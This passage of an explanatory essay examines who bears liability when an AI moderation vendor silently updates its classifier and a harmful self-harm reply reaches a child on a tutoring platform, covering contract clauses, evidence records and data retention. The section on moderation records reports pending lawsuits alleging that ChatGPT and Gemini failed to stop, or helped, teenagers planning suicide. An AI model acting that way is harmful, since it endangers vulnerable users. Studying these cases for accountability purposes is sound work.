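Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that each company in a chain like this one controls only one part. A company can usually see only one or two steps along the chain, a limit they call the *accountability horizon*. The vendor didn't know that a 14-year-old would read the reply, and the tutoring company didn't know how the vendor had tested its new model, so neither could properly judge the risk of using that model with a reader that age.

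The law can put a duty on a company that has no means of fulfilling it. Cobbe and colleagues objected that, under the draft AI Act, a customer that found a new use for a system would become responsible for how somebody else had trained it. The final Act partly answers this by requiring the original provider to share documentation and disclose known failures. Cobbe and colleagues see a similar mismatch in data protection law, which treats the customer as the controller, or party in charge, although the vendor designs the service and sets the terms. Vendors tend to call themselves processors even when they use customers' data to improve their own products, which probably makes them controllers. EU courts look at the facts rather than the label, but somebody has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

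The opposing view is that the tutoring company should answer for everything. It chose the vendor, set the threshold and offered a chatbot to children, and the parents have no way to find out which of four companies changed what. If the company always has to pay, it has good reason to test its vendors, choose a better one and buy insurance. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the difficulty of finding one culprit had already led to arguments for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Some lawmakers have moved in this direction, through DORA for banks and through a Connecticut rule that since October 2026 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

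This argument is stronger on compensating the family than on preventing the next injury. The tutoring company could have caught Monday's change in time by testing hourly. The vendor could have warned it in advance with one email, but has less reason to do so if it never pays for the consequences. It seems best to let the family claim full compensation from the tutoring company, which could then recover the vendor's share. The GDPR works this way for data protection claims. If the tutoring company had not tested its classifier since the summer, its share would be much larger.

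That arrangement fails if the contract prevents the company from recovering anything, or if nobody can show whose share was whose.

### What to ask for in the contract

Cobbe and colleagues describe standard agreements that let vendors change, cancel or withdraw a service at will and disclaim responsibility for what happens through its use. Agreements also commonly cap the vendor's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, which is zero for a free endpoint. At Microsoft's 2024 price, the tutoring service would pay $292,000 a year for its two million daily checks, and a cap of that size may not cover one serious injury.

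The last column below is an estimate, based on what the law already requires and what vendors already offer to everyone.

| What the operator needs | What standard terms usually give | What a small customer can realistically get |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of a new model | The vendor may change the service at any time | A public changelog or mailing list; a firm promise only in a paid contract |
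| A fixed version | Depends on the product, and the vendor can retire it | Yes, if the vendor offers dated versions to everyone, as OpenAI does |
| Notice of incidents within 24 hours | Notice of data breaches "without undue delay" | The standard term; a number of hours only from a vendor that wants the business |
| Audit rights | A report by the vendor's own auditor | The report, but hardly ever an inspection |
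| Limits on data use | Often no training without consent | Yes, from vendors that make this their default |
| Help on exit | Deletion or return of data | Deletion, but rarely a transition period |
| Compensation for wrong verdicts | None, or up to the cap | Hardly ever more than the cap |

A small customer should use its limited bargaining power to get notice of changes, because it can get most other things it might ask for as standard features or do without them. A short clause can require the vendor to announce any change to the model 30 days in advance and keep the old version available during that time. A vendor that already keeps dated versions can do this easily. If the vendor refuses, the customer can ask for the right to cancel without a penalty after an unannounced change.

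The usual incident clause requires notice "without undue delay", which leaves room for argument. Mixpanel took 16 days to give OpenAI the dataset stolen in its 2025 breach. The clause also covers only personal data, so it wouldn't apply to a fault that returned wrong scores for a day. The operator should ask for notice of such faults as well as data breaches. A vendor that serves banks may have a DORA supplement with stricter terms, and a small customer can ask for the same document.

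Fellows advises employers to check their contracts for commitments on bias testing, audits and indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's losses when somebody else sues, but the vendor can pay only what its assets and insurance allow. The tutoring company should also compare the vendor's promises with its own promises to schools. If the company promises to tell schools about any incident within 24 hours, but the vendor sets no deadline for telling the company, the company bears the risk of any delay.

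### Records that can settle who was at fault

Suppose the parents' lawyer asks whether the old model would have stopped Monday's reply. If the vendor still offers that version, the company can run the reply through it. Otherwise the company has to estimate from its reference set. In the earlier example, the new model missed 140 harmful texts, and the old one had caught 60 of these. That suggests a 43% chance that the old model would have caught the reply, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that British and American civil courts generally use.

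But the reply was about self-harm, and the update may have affected that category more than others. If the new model missed 65 self-harm texts and the old one had caught 45 of these (invented figures), the chance that the old model would have caught the reply rises to 69%. A court may not rely on such statistics alone, but an operator that kept only the totals could calculate only the overall chance, not the one for self-harm.

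For the verdict itself, the record that the company saves for its exit plan needs a few more fields, such as the vendor's request number:

| Field | Monday's reply | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21:14:07 | Whether the update came first |
| Message number | A random number | Which text in the chat history the verdict belongs to |
| Vendor's request number | As returned | Where the vendor can look in its own log |
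| Model requested and reported | "Latest"; none reported | Whether the company could have fixed the version |
| All scores and flags | Self-harm 0.31, and the other categories | What the company received |
| Types of input covered | Text | Whether a zero means harmless or unchecked |
| Threshold and settings in use | 0.4, unchanged since 3 November | Whether the company or its gateway changed a rule |
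| Action | Delivered, with no human review | What the company did with the verdict |

The company has to save these details as they arrive because, as Schnurr points out, customers of an internet service typically can't see the supplier's logs. The gateway should keep the same record separately. If the two records show different scores for the same request number, something changed the verdict between them.

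**Moderation records can also be used as evidence against the company that keeps them.** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. Their complaint says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score over 50%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Courthouse News reports the parents' argument that the systems tracked his decline "but never stopped" it. The parents also allege that his last image, of a noose, scored 0% for self-harm. OpenAI's moderation model checks images for self-harm, so a 0% score would be a missed detection rather than a category the model doesn't check.

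OpenAI also relies on records, arguing that the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death and directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). An operator worried by this case would do better to make sure that somebody acts on high scores and that the record shows it than to keep fewer scores, because the most damaging entry is a flag with no response.

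Missing records make it harder for people who sue to prove their case. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the applicants' expert couldn't study age because the data didn't include it. In another case, the parents of a 13-year-old allege that Google's Gemini chatbot helped her plan her suicide on a school laptop. The school's monitoring software raised the alarm, and the parents allege that Google's products never did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). The family has had to build its case on the school's logs, which contain Gemini's replies only where the girl pasted or repeated them. No court has ruled on these allegations.

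### Keeping evidence without keeping every message

The GDPR requires a company to keep no more personal data than it needs, and for no longer than it needs it. If the company had tried to comply by deleting every text that the classifier didn't flag, it would have deleted the reply that hurt the girl. It can instead leave the text in the chat history that students already see and store only the message number with the verdict, so that it has one copy of the text to protect and delete.

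Claims can arrive years later, especially from children, because in many places the time limit starts only when they turn 18. The company can't justify keeping every student's messages for that long. But much of the evidence about the vendor contains no student data at all:

| Record | Student data? | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set results, thresholds, vendor notices, contracts | No, if the test texts contain no identifying details | Ten years, the usual outer limit for EU product liability claims |
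| Verdict records | Yes, through the message number | Six months to a year |
| Message texts | Yes | As long as the product needs the chat history |
| Everything about a reported injury | Yes | Until the claim is over |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which is a reasonable minimum for other products too. Storing nightly results for ten years costs little, since 2,000 verdicts a night take up about 73 MB a year. The GDPR lets a company keep data that it needs for a legal claim even if the user asks for deletion. This exception covers the girl's conversation once her parents complain, but it doesn't let the company keep a million other students' messages in case one of them sues.

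If the company deletes a text but may later need to show which text a verdict belonged to, it can keep a hash of the text, made with a secret key. An ordinary hash gives too little protection, because anyone who obtained the records could hash common sentences and look for matches.

### Evidence to preserve after a supplier's incident

A supplier's public statement describes what happened on the supplier's systems. Sharma argued in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* (August 2026) that it should not be the customer's only evidence. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI described an outside investigation and new limits on releasing code. This is useful to a customer, but it doesn't show whether the customer itself had installed one of the malicious packages. Sharma adds that such an attack is not automatically a "serious incident" under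 the AI Act. The customer still has to decide whether the attack affected its own system, and be able to show how it reached that decision.

For the tutoring company, a useful file would contain:

- dated copies of every version of the supplier's statement, because details can change;
- its own lock files, installation logs and outgoing connections for the whole period;
- a list of the keys it replaced, with the times and proof that the old ones stopped working;
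- reference set results from before, during and after the incident, and any verdicts it rechecked;
- its questions to the supplier and the answers, or the dates on which it got none;
- its conclusion, who reached it and why, even if the conclusion is that no student was affected.

Rebuilding an infected machine erases most of the evidence on it, so somebody has to copy the disk and logs first. The company should also pause the automatic deletion of verdict records from the affected period, or they might be deleted while the supplier is still investigating.

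The same file would help with Monday's silent update. If the vendor denies changing anything, the nightly tests show that the change happened between 03:00 on Monday and 03:00 on Tuesday, but not whether it came before the girl's conversation. The verdict records can narrow that period. Many students type the same short messages every day, such as "ok" or "thanks", and the keyed hashes identify verdicts on identical texts. The scores for these messages should stay nearly constant until the vendor switches models and then shift together, which could date the change to within a few minutes.
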